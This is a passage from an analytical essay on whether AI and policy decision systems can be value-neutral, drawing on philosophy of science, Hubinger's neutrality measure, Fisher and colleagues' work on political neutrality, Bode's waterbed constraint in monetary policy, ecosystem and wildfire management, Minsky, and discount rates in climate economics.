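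Gregor Betz defended the ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can hedge by giving a range instead of a number, or by saying what follows with and without the doubtful slides. If they hedge enough, their statements become as certain as the everyday facts people rely on no matter what is at stake, and they no longer have to weigh the consequences of error. But a report with this much hedging may be too vague to help anyone, and scientists still have to decide which possibilities to mention.

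*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning, but it starts from this assumption and notes that philosophers of science still debate it. I think Betz's defence of the ideal works for many reports, including those in which advisers set out one option for each set of values. It does not help a decision system that has to act. An engineer can report a 20% chance of a shortage, but the system must set a switch open or closed, and Jeffrey himself left such decisions to people who weigh the consequences. If the ideal survives, it applies to measurements and forecasts of stability, but not to the choice of a target.

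### Neutral relative to a function

Phillips-Brown carries the same structure over from science to algorithms. A system is neutral only if no value other than its own aim plays a role in how it delivers its results. A guide whose job is to show tourists the local sights is not neutral if he takes them to shops that pay him a commission. A system's aim here is the function that makes it the kind of system it is, so a search engine aims at relevance even if its owner wants profit. By this definition, a system for holding a grid at 50 Hz can be neutral as long as supply is sufficient.

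A decision system cannot be neutral when its aim does not determine the result. According to Phillips-Brown, this can happen in several ways, and each applies to stability.

- *Several dimensions.* One web page about hurricanes is more detailed, and another covers a better-known storm. Relevance alone does not rank them. Nor does stability alone rank a system that resists shocks against one that recovers quickly.
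- *Arbitrary thresholds.* An algorithm that sorts foster children by the risk of returning them to their families needs to know how likely abuse must be to count as a high risk. A limit on instability also has to be set somewhere.
- *Joint aims.* A single score for defendants awaiting trial combines the risk that they will commit a crime with the risk that they will not turn up in court. A system that has to keep both prices and employment steady also needs a rate of exchange between the two.

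Choosing at random does not avoid the problem. Suppose the operator must cut off one of six power lines, two in town and four in the country. A lottery among the lines gives each a one in six chance, but makes the power cut twice as likely to hit the country as the town. A lottery that first picks town or country makes the two equally likely, but gives each town line a one in four chance and each country line a one in eight chance. Phillips-Brown makes this point about a newspaper that picks a candidate to interview. One lottery is neutral between individuals and another is neutral between parties, but no lottery is neutral in both ways.

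Phillips-Brown also distinguishes values that *supplement* an aim from values that *override* it. The aim of keeping the frequency at 50 Hz doesn't determine whom to cut off in a shortage, so the operator needs other values to supplement it. Those values don't have to override the aim, as they would if the operator let the frequency sag to spare a friend's factory. An operator can also be *locally* neutral by keeping one kind of value, such as party politics, out of the decision.

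Local neutrality is an achievement, but people can still have grounds to complain about a system that has it. Suppose the operator always cuts off the line with the fewest customers. Rural residents lose power in every shortage, though nobody intends to harm them, and they can point out that another reasonable rule would have spared them. They would have no such complaint if every reasonable rule had the same result. This fits the first two premises of the main argument, because people have grounds to object to a stability metric when other defensible settings would have treated them better.

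Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself. For example, a search engine that refuses to show images of child abuse overrides relevance, and is better for it. What matters is which values play a role and how. Phillips-Brown also notes that the definition takes a system's aim as given. A system whose function was to keep one family in power could therefore count as neutral under it.

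### Where values enter, and a neutral search

Values can enter an optimisation at stages other than the choice of aim. Laufer and colleagues describe the stages from the first model to the final decision, and these apply to the power cut.

| Stage | A choice in the power cut | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | minimise the number of homes without power | the same thinly populated districts lose power each time |
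| Decision variable | which lines to switch off | paying factories to use less is not an option |
| Constraints | hospitals must keep their power | clinics just outside the definition get no protection |
| Measurement | measure harm by what customers would pay to avoid it | poor districts look cheap to cut off |
| Approximation | accept any plan within 5% of the best score | the software's method picks among plans that hit different people |

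At the measurement stage, which is easy to overlook, the choice of data can turn an objective that sounds fair to everyone into a different one. Laufer and colleagues cite an algorithm that helped distribute health care to 200 million Americans a year. It used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, the algorithm recommended fewer of them for extra help.

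Laufer and colleagues also point out that if "minimise" is changed to "maximise", the computer still returns an optimal solution, which is now the worst plan available. They use this to show that calling a decision optimal does not justify it. But the example also suggests that the search is neutral even if the goal isn't, because the same software works for either goal.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, tries to make this idea precise. Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, proposes splitting an AI system into a value-laden objective and a value-neutral procedure for pursuing it. The procedure is neutral, relative to a set of goals, if it does not tend to help some of them more than others. He measures departures from neutrality by

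N = the standard deviation, over all goals Y in the set, of V_Y(π_Y) − V_Y(π₀).

Here π_Y is the plan that the procedure finds for goal Y, π₀ is doing nothing, and V_Y is the expected score under Y, with later results counting for less. The standard deviation measures how spread out the gains are. If the gains for three goals are all 5, N is 0. If they are 9, 5 and 1, the average is still 5, but N is about 3.3.

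This matters for stability because some goals are easier to optimise than others. Statisticians publish price indices every month, while evidence of how much people trust one another is scarce and vague. A procedure that works well only with plentiful data would favour stable prices over trust, even if its users cared equally about both. Hubinger worries about this kind of bias towards goals that are easy to specify.

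The formula itself involves value choices. Someone has to pick the set of goals and put their gains into comparable units, and the "doing nothing" baseline has the same problems as such baselines had in the work on side effects. In the comments under the post, one reader doubted that objective and procedure could be cleanly separated. According to another comment, if the set includes a hopeless goal, such as building perpetual motion machines, even an apparently neutral procedure will score badly, since nothing can advance that goal. Hubinger offers the measure as a starting point, and it is best read that way. It gives a clear meaning to the claim that a search is more or less neutral, but someone still has to supply the objective.

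### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue on four theoretical grounds that AI systems that answer political questions cannot be neutral. First, the idea of neutrality already affirms values such as tolerance and civility. Second, there is no neutral point between left and right, since moderate views are political too. Third, doing nothing favours the stronger side. Fourth, nobody can check whether a decision was neutral, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

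These reasons are not equally strong. Hidden intentions make neutrality hard to verify but do not rule it out. The remark about moderates counts against a system that always takes the middle view, but not against one that tells people where to vote or sets out the arguments on each side. The reason about inaction concerns neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already given up. The reason about tolerance does show that nobody can be neutral about everything. But a state that treats Catholics and Protestants alike is neutral between them, though not towards someone who wants to persecute one of them. In discussing alternative views, Fisher and colleagues similarly allow that one can perhaps justify political principles neutrally if one accepts that this rests on values such as tolerance. Their technical reasons, such as biased training data, apply to AI systems as people now build them.

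Since Raz held that neutrality comes in degrees, they propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | What happens | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | the system declines to answer | people may not learn what their rights are |
| Avoidance | it gives related facts but no answer | a figure can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | it presents all reasonable views | someone must decide which are reasonable |
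| Output transparency | it labels a biased answer as biased | the answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | it treats all users and similar topics alike | answers do not fit individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | it mirrors each user's own bias | it may reinforce that bias |
| System transparency | its developers publish its biases | the biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | many systems with different biases coexist | people may face confusion and misinformation |

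Approximating neutrality requires a single target, and these techniques do not share one. Uniform neutrality gives every user the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives users different ones. Fisher and colleagues rate all eight techniques for fairness, which they define as promoting impartial treatment of all viewpoints. That is very close to their definition of neutrality, yet output transparency, system transparency and reflective neutrality all fail on it. These three are ways of coping without neutrality, though they may well be useful.

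Fisher and colleagues also tested several language models. GPT-4o presented a range of views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, as the researchers wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same for 68.8% of the questions about universal human rights, where they wanted direct answers. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The test also required someone to decide beforehand which subjects are open to reasonable disagreement.

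Several of these techniques suit a chatbot better than a grid operator. If the operator refuses to decide which customers to cut off, the frequency falls until automatic switches disconnect them in an order that somebody set earlier. In this case, Fisher and colleagues are right that inaction is not neutral.

### Counting everyone equally

A decision is *impartial* between people if it would stay the same when they swapped places, whereas neutrality, in the sense that matters to Rawls, is between their views about how to live. The operator might still say that a rota of one hour for each district is neutral because it treats everyone the same, but that is impartiality.

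Impartiality does not settle who should lose power. A plan that does the least total harm, whoever suffers it, is as impartial as the rota, but it might cut off a district of holiday homes for all ten hours. To choose between the two plans, the operator has to decide whether sharing the outages equally matters more than minimising total harm.

Impartiality also conflicts with some moral views. People who believe that a town should look after its own residents before strangers on the same power line do not accept that everyone counts equally. They may be wrong, but the operator cannot say so and remain neutral. Rawls could reply that equal treatment belongs to justice and not to any conception of the good, so a state can insist on it and still be neutral between religions. That is a fair defence of equal treatment, but anyone who wants to do the least harm also has to compare an hour without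 heating with an hour without television, which requires a view about what matters in a life.

Whether the invented town's council is impartial in counting only casual workers depends on its reason. It is not impartial if it counts them because they are its supporters. If it applies a rule that only people with low incomes count, and would count anyone whose income fell that low, it is impartial, but the rule is a moral position that many people reject.

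### Which neutrality survives

The main argument rules out neutrality of effect wherever defensible settings rank the policies differently, because any setting a system uses will leave some people worse off than another setting would. This is a modest result, since Rawls had already given up neutrality of effect for politics in general.

By the same argument, the choice of settings cannot be neutral in procedure either, at least when interests conflict. Turning "keep the grid stable" into a plan for the ten districts requires some view about which losses matter and how to share them. Once somebody has made that choice, much of the remaining work can be neutral in procedure. Engineers with opposite politics can get the same frequency measurement, and a computer can search for the plan with the best score without favouring anyone, to the extent that its search method works equally well for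 different goals.

Neutrality of aim is still possible. A council can choose a 20-year horizon solely because it distrusts longer forecasts, and civil servants can count only casual workers solely because the law tells them to, whatever the legislators intended. Local neutrality is also possible, and it is often what people want when they ask an official to be neutral. But neutrality of aim is not worth much to the people who lose. A council that knows its metric will harm casual workers and doesn't care is just as neutral in aim as one that doesn't know and would change the metric if it found out.

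## Fast and slow fluctuations

A council that has settled on a 20-year horizon must still choose a time scale, by deciding whether to smooth fluctuations that last months, years or decades. Suppose one worker earns 100, 50, 100 and 50 in four successive years, and another earns 100, 100, 50 and 50. Both incomes average 75 and are 25 away from that average every year, so they have the same *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean (here 25² = 625). But the invented town's metric, which adds up the changes from one period to the next, gives the first worker a score of 150 and the second a score of 50. The second score is lower because that worker's income fluctuates more slowly, and the metric gives slow fluctuations less weight.

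This matters because, for one large class of systems, the council provably cannot always reduce fast and slow fluctuations together.

### Splitting a variance by speed

A chord on a piano is a mixture of low and high notes, and in the same way a series of incomes or prices is a mixture of slow and fast waves. A wave's *frequency* is the number of cycles it completes in a given time. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole series, as Brock, Durlauf and Rondina (2008) explain in *Design Limits and Dynamic Policy Analysis*. In symbols,

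var(x) = ∫ f(ω) dω, with ω running from −π to π.

Here ω is the frequency, and f(ω), the *power* at ω, measures how much variance the waves around that frequency contribute. Waves near ω = 0 take a very long time to complete a cycle. Those at π and −π are the fastest the data can show, going up in one period and down in the next. Brock and colleagues count cycles of eight years or more as slow, cycles of two to eight years as business cycles, and shorter cycles as fast.

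### The Bode constraint

The engineer Hendrik Bode found in the 1930s that a controller pays for calm at some frequencies with turbulence at others. Suppose a central bank replaces one rule for setting interest rates with another. The *sensitivity* S(ω) describes the effect of the switch: |S(ω)|² is the factor by which the new rule multiplies the power at frequency ω. For a system with one variable, Brock and colleagues' version of Bode's result is

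∫ log |S(ω)|² dω = 0, again from −π to π.

The logarithm is negative where the new rule reduces power and positive where it increases it. The integral can be zero only if every reduction comes with an increase elsewhere. For example, halving the power over one band of frequencies exactly balances doubling it over another band of the same width. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another.

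The proof requires the system to be linear, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect. The system must also be backward-looking, which means that its present state depends on its past and on new shocks but not on what people expect. Both rules must keep the system stable. Finally, the controller must respond only to past values, not to the current shock. This last condition creates the trade-off, because a controller that could respond to every shock as it arrived could cancel it, and nothing would fluctuate.

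Brock and Durlauf (2004), in *Elements of a Theory of Design Limits to Optimal Policy*, compare a rule with having no control. If the system would be unstable without control, the integral is positive instead of zero, so the increases must outweigh the reductions.

### A worked case

Let x be the gap between a town's income and its normal level, and suppose that nine tenths of any gap carries over to the next period:

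x(t) = 0.9 x(t−1) + shock(t), where the shocks are independent and have a variance of 1.

The council knows last period's gap, so it can offset the part that would carry over. If it offsets all of that part, only the new shock remains, so x(t) = shock(t).

If the shocks alone have a power of 1 at every frequency, the power of x without control is 1/(1 − 0.9)² = 100 at the slowest frequency and 1/(1 + 0.9)² ≈ 0.28 at the fastest. With full control, it is 1 everywhere, so control cuts the power of the slowest waves by a factor of 100 and raises that of the fastest by a factor of about 3.6. Control reduces the power of cycles longer than about 5.7 periods and raises that of shorter ones. Faster waves grow because control removes persistence, which had a smoothing effect. When gaps fade slowly, one period resembles the next, but without persistence a very good period can come straight before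 a very bad one.

The table adds a partial control, which leaves half of each gap to carry over. Its figures are rounded.

| Share of the gap that carries over | Variance from cycles longer than 5.7 periods | Variance from shorter cycles | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no control) | 4.98 | 0.29 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 (partial control) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.33 |
| 0 (full control) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

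Full control lowers total variance by about 80%, so it does more than move variance from one time scale to another. The constraint keeps the average *logarithm* of power the same, so a large cut at time scales with a lot of power can require only a small increase at those with little. The people affected by the increase may not be the ones who benefit from the cut.

Full control gives the lowest total variance here. Brock and Durlauf show that the variance-minimising rule always makes power equal at all frequencies, leaving nothing predictable in the series. But total variance gives fast and slow variance equal weight. If fast variance counts three times as much as slow, the weighted variance is about 5.8 for no control, 2.2 for partial control and 2.3 for full control, so partial control is best. Partial control becomes better than full control when fast variance counts about 2.5 times as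 much as slow.

### Why weight all speeds equally?

Brock and colleagues see no reason in principle for a central bank to judge monetary policy by total variance, as economists usually do. If people's enjoyment of what they consume today depends on what they consumed before, for instance, fluctuations of different speeds hurt them to different degrees. *Robust frequency-based monetary policy rules* (Dück and Verona, 2023) reports that the economist Christopher Otrok used preferences of this kind to derive weights for different frequencies, and found that the weights can differ by more than nine to one.

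The right weights may also depend on whose incomes are fluctuating. One bad month may leave a family without savings unable to pay the rent, while a family with savings can get through that month but not a bad decade. Brock and colleagues mention that large seasonal fluctuations linked to farming were a major reason for creating the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Reducing those fluctuations lowered risk for farmers in particular.

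The constraint also means that some choices have much worse side effects than others. Brock and Durlauf show that if a rule multiplies the height of the waves by M or less, with M below 1, over a share s of the frequency range, then somewhere outside that band it must multiply their height by at least M^(−s/(1−s)).

In quarterly data, the fastest cycle takes two quarters, and cycles longer than eight years take up only a sixteenth of the frequency range. A rule could therefore halve the height of all these slow cycles while making the faster ones, at best, only about 5% higher. If a rule instead made every faster cycle just 10% lower, at least one slow cycle would have to become almost five times as high. A government that promises slightly steadier quarters may therefore be accepting very large swings over decades. Brock and Durlauf warn that suppressing slow cycles can also do harm, by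 amplifying a strong fast one that already exists, such as the yearly rise in activity before Christmas.

### Three chairmen and a formula

Brock and colleagues applied this analysis to the Federal Reserve under Arthur Burns, Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan. Other economists had estimated how interest rates responded to inflation and output under each chairman. Brock and colleagues put the resulting rules into models of the American economy and compared them with the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate at 1.5 times inflation plus 0.5 times the *output gap*. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain.

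The table shows results from a backward-looking model, using the version of each chairman's rule in which interest rates adjust at once.

| Variance | Taylor rule | Volcker | Greenspan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, total | 12.2 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Inflation, slow | 11.0 | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Output gap, total | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Output gap, slow | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Output gap, business cycle | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

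Volcker's rule gives lower inflation variance than the Taylor rule and almost the same total variance of output. But business-cycle swings in output are about a quarter smaller under Volcker's rule, and slow swings are about a sixth larger. Volcker's rule looks better on both counts if only the totals matter, but someone who fears long slumps more than short recessions might prefer the Taylor rule.

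The trade-off worsens when the model includes the Federal Reserve's habit of changing interest rates gradually. Volcker's rule then lowers the variance of slow inflation fluctuations only from 11.0 to 10.5, while the variance of slow output fluctuations rises from 3.0 to 4.6.

Brock and colleagues also traced the best available combinations of inflation and output variance for a "dove", who cares mostly about output, and a "hawk", who cares mostly about inflation. In the backward-looking model, moving from the dove's preferences to the hawk's lowers the total variance of inflation and raises that of output, as expected. But at business-cycle frequencies, which cover cycles of two to eight years, both variances rise.

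These variances come from models, not from measurements of what happened under each chairman. This helps in comparing the rules, because the models apply the same shocks to every rule, whereas the real chairmen faced different ones. But the results are only as reliable as the models. Burns's rule makes the backward-looking model unstable, so its variances there are infinite, yet it gives the lowest output variance of any rule in a second model, in which expectations matter.

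### Where the constraint loosens

Greenspan's rule does at least as well as the Taylor rule in every row of the table. This would be impossible with one variable, but the constraint is weaker with several. It then applies to the determinant of a matrix that contains each variable's power and a term for how the variables move together. For two variables, the determinant at each frequency is the product of the two powers minus the squared size of that term.

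Suppose inflation and output each have a power of 2 at some frequency, and the squared size of the term connecting them is 3. The determinant is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. If a policy cuts both powers to 1 and removes the connection between the variables, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0, which is still 1. Both variables are steadier, and the constraint still holds. A policy cannot do this at every frequency if the two variables are unconnected to begin with.

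A rule that reduces the variance of each variable may still carry a risk. When Brock and colleagues let interest rates adjust gradually in the backward-looking model, Greenspan's rule could almost eliminate a slow disturbance or make it nearly five times as large as under the Taylor rule, depending on the mix of inflation and output in the disturbance. They call this exposure to unfavourable combinations *fragility*, and it does not show up in the variance of each variable.

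Expectations loosen the constraint further. If firms trust the central bank to respond to rising inflation, they may raise their prices less as soon as a shock arrives. The bank's rule can then dampen a shock that the bank itself observes too late. Brock and colleagues prove that the integral then depends on the rule and can be negative, so a policy can reduce variance at every frequency. In their second model, switching from the Taylor rule to Greenspan's rule cuts the variance of slow output fluctuations from 4.1 to 1.8 and that of business-cycle fluctuations from 4.8 to 2.3, with inflation almost unchanged.

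Trade-offs remain despite this. In the same model, Volcker's rule lowers slow inflation variance from 1.3 to 1.0 but raises slow output variance from 4.1 to 7.2. A version of the waterbed effect still holds among rules that give the integral the same value.

### Rules that work across models

Because a central bank does not know which model is right, Dück and Verona looked for rules that perform well on average in 9 models of the euro area and 29 of the United States. They also varied which frequencies of fluctuation the rules were chosen to minimise. In one euro-area model, they first found the rule that minimises the total variance of inflation, then the rules that each minimise only one part of it. The table shows how the variances under these later rules differ from those under the first.

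| What the rule minimises | Total | Fast | Business cycle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business-cycle inflation | +11% | −10% | −2% | +60% |
| Slow inflation | +10% | +40% | +7% | −19% |

A bank that cared only about business cycles would do 2% better on its target but increase the variance of slow fluctuations in inflation by 60%. This trade looks reckless to anyone who gives those slow fluctuations even modest weight.

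Across the American models, the best rule for minimising total inflation variance has an average coefficient on inflation of 2.2 and also keeps interest rates close to their previous level. If only business-cycle inflation counts, or only slow inflation, the average falls to 1.8. If the bank wants one rule that works across all the models, the coefficient falls to 0.9 when all inflation variance counts and 0.7 when only one of those two parts does. Uncertainty about the facts therefore changes the recommended response more than the choice of time scale does. An updated version of the work, Dück and Verona's *Beyond one-size-fits-all* (2025), concludes that ignoring this uncertainty makes policy perform much worse, while guarding against it worsens performance only a little.

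Dück and Verona argue that central banks should not fine-tune fast fluctuations. They cite 2021 speeches in which Christine Lagarde of the ECB and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, advised against reacting to temporary inflation. A sensible reason for this is that interest rates take time to work, but nobody can be sure how long a fluctuation will last while it is happening. Inflation in the euro area kept rising after Lagarde's speech and passed 10% in the autumn of 2022.

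A choice that looks purely technical can also introduce a weighting. Dück and Verona measure economic activity by output growth, partly because it is easier to compute than the output gap. Growth is the change in output from one quarter to the next, so its variance gives more weight to fast fluctuations than to slow ones. A half-year cycle in output adds about a hundred times as much to that variance as an eight-year cycle of the same height. Dück and Verona partly offset this weighting by also testing goals that include only the business-cycle part of growth.

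### Smoothing a lake, a fishery and a pasture

Most ecosystems are not linear, and a small change can tip them into a different state. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, argue that managers who reduce the natural variation of an ecosystem also make it less resilient. They trace the mistake to an approach that treats problems as clearly defined, fairly simple and roughly linear. Their "Golden Rule" is that management should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. They generalise this rule from cases, and someone still has to judge which variation is critical.

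Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) tested the idea with computer models in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*. One model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which stays clear when little phosphorus flows into it, cycles between states above a yearly load of 1.47 grams per square metre, and stays murky and full of algae above 1.84 grams. In the simulation, the operator of a sewage plant adjusts its discharges slightly to offset recent shocks. Water quality then varies less over cycles shorter than about six years and more over longer ones, and the lake leaves its clear state at a lower load than it would without these adjustments.

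The other two models gave similar results. When a manager smoothed a fishery's yearly catch, the fish population collapsed at a lower intensity of fishing. When a rancher controlled woody plants to keep the grass supply steady from year to year, the grass gave way to woodland at a lower number of cattle. Carpenter and colleagues also simulated the opposite policy on the pasture, allowing more fast variation to reduce slow variation. Grass then stayed plentiful at every number of cattle they tried.

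A likely explanation is that fast shocks tend to cancel out before they push a system far, while a slow fluctuation pushes in one direction for long enough to carry it over a threshold. Suppressing fluctuations can do other harm. An ecosystem often fluctuates more as it approaches a threshold, so a manager who suppresses them loses that warning. Managers also learn less about how the ecosystem responds to unusual conditions, and its plants and animals may become less hardy.

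Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small family of models and that no theory as complete as Bode's exists for nonlinear systems. Their simulations show that smoothing can cause a collapse, but not how often it does. In the fishery, smoothing also slightly increased the average catch, which probably caused part of the damage.

Where the effect is real, it weakens one kind of disagreement about values. A fisher who wants steady catches this year and a conservationist who wants fish in fifty years both lose if the population collapses, so the fisher also has a reason to tolerate some variation, though they may still disagree about how much. *Don't fence me in* (2015), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's account of the research, says the findings are not an argument against managing ecosystems, but people may need to redefine what levels of change are acceptable.

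### Small fires and large ones

Forest fires are the best-known real case of suppressed variation. In 1935 the United States Forest Service began requiring crews to put out every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. Scars in old trees show that before then, low fires often burned grass and young trees in the dry pine forests of the American West but left most of the large trees alive. Without those fires, fuel built up as it did in the national parks, and a fire that escapes control can now climb into the treetops and kill whole stands.

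The evidence is more mixed for other vegetation. Richard Minnich compared brushland on both sides of the Mexican border in *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Northern Baja California* (1983), using satellite images from 1972 to 1980. He found larger fires on the American side, where crews fought them, and concluded that suppression had reduced the number of fires but not the area burned. Jon Keeley, C. J. Fotheringham and Marco Morais disagreed in *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes* (1999). California's fire records showed no increase in the size of brushland fires since 1910, and the large fires did not depend on old, built-up fuel. Differences between the two sides of the border other than firefighting may also have affected Minnich's comparison.

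Suppression can make the average fire more severe even if no fuel builds up. Crews can put out fires more easily in mild weather than in hot, dry wind, so the fires that escape them are mostly severe. Mark Kreider and colleagues simulated this in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation* (2024). In their model, the effect over a human lifetime was larger than that of fuel build-up or climate change alone. A fire service that counts how many fires it puts out on the first day would not notice this.

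### Calm and debt

The American economist Hyman Minsky proposed a similar mechanism for finance, summarised in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992). He divided borrowers by how they expect to pay. *Hedge* borrowers earn enough to pay the interest and repay the debt. *Speculative* borrowers can pay the interest but must take out a new loan when the old one falls due. *Ponzi* borrowers cannot pay the interest, and depend on borrowing more or selling what they own at a higher price.

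Minsky argued that long prosperity moves an economy from the first kind of borrowing towards the other two. After years without a crisis, lenders ask for less security, and cautious firms lose business to bolder ones. Then a modest rise in interest rates can force many borrowers to sell assets at once, which lowers prices and ruins other borrowers. This process differs from the Bode constraint because calm changes how people behave, and so changes the system.

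Minsky's account is a hypothesis, and the calm years before the financial crisis of 2008 are only one case in its favour. In *Learning from History* (2018), Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer used data from 60 countries, covering up to 211 years, and found that a banking crisis was more likely after a long period of unusually low stock market volatility, and that credit grew in the meantime. This is good evidence that crises tend to follow calm, but weaker evidence that calm causes them, since easy credit could produce both. Either way, a supervisor who judged financial stability by low volatility would have been most satisfied in some of the years when the risk of a crisis was growing.

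## How much future people count

Suppressing every small fire, or lending freely through a long boom, can bring years of calm but lead to a disaster later, and the people who enjoy the calm may not be the ones who suffer the disaster. A council that wants its stability metric to include such losses needs a long time horizon, and it has to decide whether a loss a hundred years from now counts as much as the same loss today. Governments usually count it for less by applying a *discount rate*, the percentage by which the weight of a benefit or harm falls with each year of delay.

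### A harm a century away

An analyst discounts a harm t years away by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. Because the rate compounds, small differences in r have very large effects over a century. The table shows how much a harm of 1,000,000 counts today if it happens in a hundred years. The amounts are in constant prices, so none of the reduction comes from inflation.

| Discount rate | What the harm counts for today |
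|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 |
| 1.4% | 249,000 |
| 2% | 138,000 |
| 3% | 52,000 |
| 4.5% | 12,300 |
| 7% | 1,150 |

A government that discounts at 2% would spend up to 138,000 now to prevent the harm, while one that discounts at 7% would not spend even 2,000.

Discounting can have the same effect as a short time horizon. The invented town's council preferred Keep when it looked 20 years ahead and Close when it looked 30 years ahead, because permanent workers' incomes halve after 20 years under Keep. Suppose the council now looks 30 years ahead but discounts each change in income by how far off it is, starting with the changes five years from now. A lower score still means more stability.

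| Discount rate | Keep | Close | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | 32.0 | Close |
| 2% | 41.9 | 27.0 | Close |
| 7% | 18.4 | 18.4 | almost a tie |
| 10% | 11.9 | 14.9 | Keep |

A council that discounts at 10% can truthfully say it has included the fall in incomes, yet it reaches the same conclusion as one that ignores everything after 20 years. Many AI systems that learn from rewards also discount later rewards, so the discount rate is easy to overlook in those systems too.

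### The Ramsey rule

People give two main reasons for discounting. The first is simply that later is later. The second is that people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra $100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The usual formula combines the two. Economists call it the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928:

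discount rate = δ + η × g.

- δ is the rate of *pure time preference*, the yearly percentage by which people's wellbeing counts for less just because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, after inflation.
- η is the *elasticity of marginal utility*, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

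The rule follows from a particular *social welfare function*, a formula that combines many people's welfare into one score for society. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) starts from a function that multiplies wellbeing at time t by e^(−δt) and adds up the results over time. If consumption grows at the rate g, people at time t consume e^(gt) times as much as people do now, so an extra dollar adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much to their wellbeing as it would now. Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the value of a future dollar falls at the rate δ + ηg.

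Only g is purely a forecast. Ramsey thought every generation's wellbeing should count equally, which makes δ zero, and those who disagree with him are also making a moral claim. The one factual reason for a small positive δ is that humanity may die out before the benefit arrives.

The third term, η, is partly factual and partly moral. Researchers can estimate it from how people insure themselves or spread their spending over their lives, but these estimates do not determine how much more a government should care about a poor generation than about a rich one.

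Different reasons can lead to the same discount rate. With δ at 0, η at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 2%. The future harm then counts for 138,000 only because people will be about seven times richer in a century. Someone who expects no growth and sets δ at 2% gets the same rate, but counts the wellbeing of people a century from now at about a seventh of ours. If people become poorer over the century, a δ of zero makes the discount rate negative, so harms to them count for more than harms to us.

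### Stern, Nordhaus and the market

The British government asked the economist Nicholas Stern to study the costs of climate change, and the *Stern Review* (2007) called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus recommended in *A Question of Balance* (2008) that governments start with modest cuts and tighten them over time. According to Drupp and colleagues, Stern's central discount rate was 1.4% and Nordhaus's long-term rate was 4.5%. At those rates, a harm a century away counted about twenty times as much for Stern as for Nordhaus.

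Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance of extinction, and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of 1.4% with growth of 1.3%. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives 4.5% with growth of 1.5%. The different growth forecasts account for at most 0.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between them. In a 2007 review of Stern's work, Nordhaus put values of δ and η close to Stern's into his own climate model, changing nothing about the climate, and the best carbon tax for the near future was roughly ten times as high.

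Nordhaus chose δ and η so that his model reproduced the returns that investors actually earn, without claiming that future people matter less. On this *descriptive* view, economists should take the discount rate from the market rather than from their own ethics.

There is a good argument for this view. If capital earns 5% a year, 7,600 invested today grows to 1,000,000 in a century, enough to pay for the whole harm in the example. A government that instead spends 100,000 to prevent the harm leaves future people worse off, since the same money would have grown to 13 million if invested. This argument rests only on the interests of future people, so those who care most about them should take it seriously.

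An investment can compensate future people for harm only if somebody makes it and keeps it for them. A government that decides against cutting emissions usually spends the money on something else or leaves it with taxpayers, so future people suffer the harm without the compensation.

It is also unclear which market rate to use. Drupp and colleagues report that between 1900 and 2016, short-term government bills around the world earned about 0.8% a year after inflation and longer-term bonds about 1.8%. At 0.8% the harm counts for about 451,000, and at 1.8% for about 168,000. Since 2000 the bonds have earned 4.8% and the bills have lost money. One of the experts they surveyed said that no interest rate exists for a hundred-year horizon.

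Critics also reject the descriptive view's reliance on market rates. These rates come from the choices of people now alive, who are mostly deciding how to spread their own money over their own lives. The people who will be alive in 2126 cannot take part in these markets. Critics add that how much living people care about the future doesn't show how much they ought to care.

Partha Dasgupta pointed out in 2007 that Stern's values would require enormous sacrifices from people today. In a simple economy where capital earns 4% and there is no technical progress, the best growth rate of consumption is (4% − δ)/η, and people must save a share of their income equal to that rate divided by 4%. With Stern's values the share is 97.5%, which hardly anyone would defend. Raising η to 2 reduces it to about 49%. Technical progress lowers these figures, but the example shows that counting all generations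 equally can be very hard on the first one, especially if society cares little about inequality.

### One number, many reasons

Drupp and colleagues tried to find out how far the disagreement went. In 2014 they asked 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals what rate a government should use for public projects that affect later generations. They received over 200 replies, most of them with figures.

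| | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended discount rate | 0% | 2% | 2.27% | 10% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 8% |
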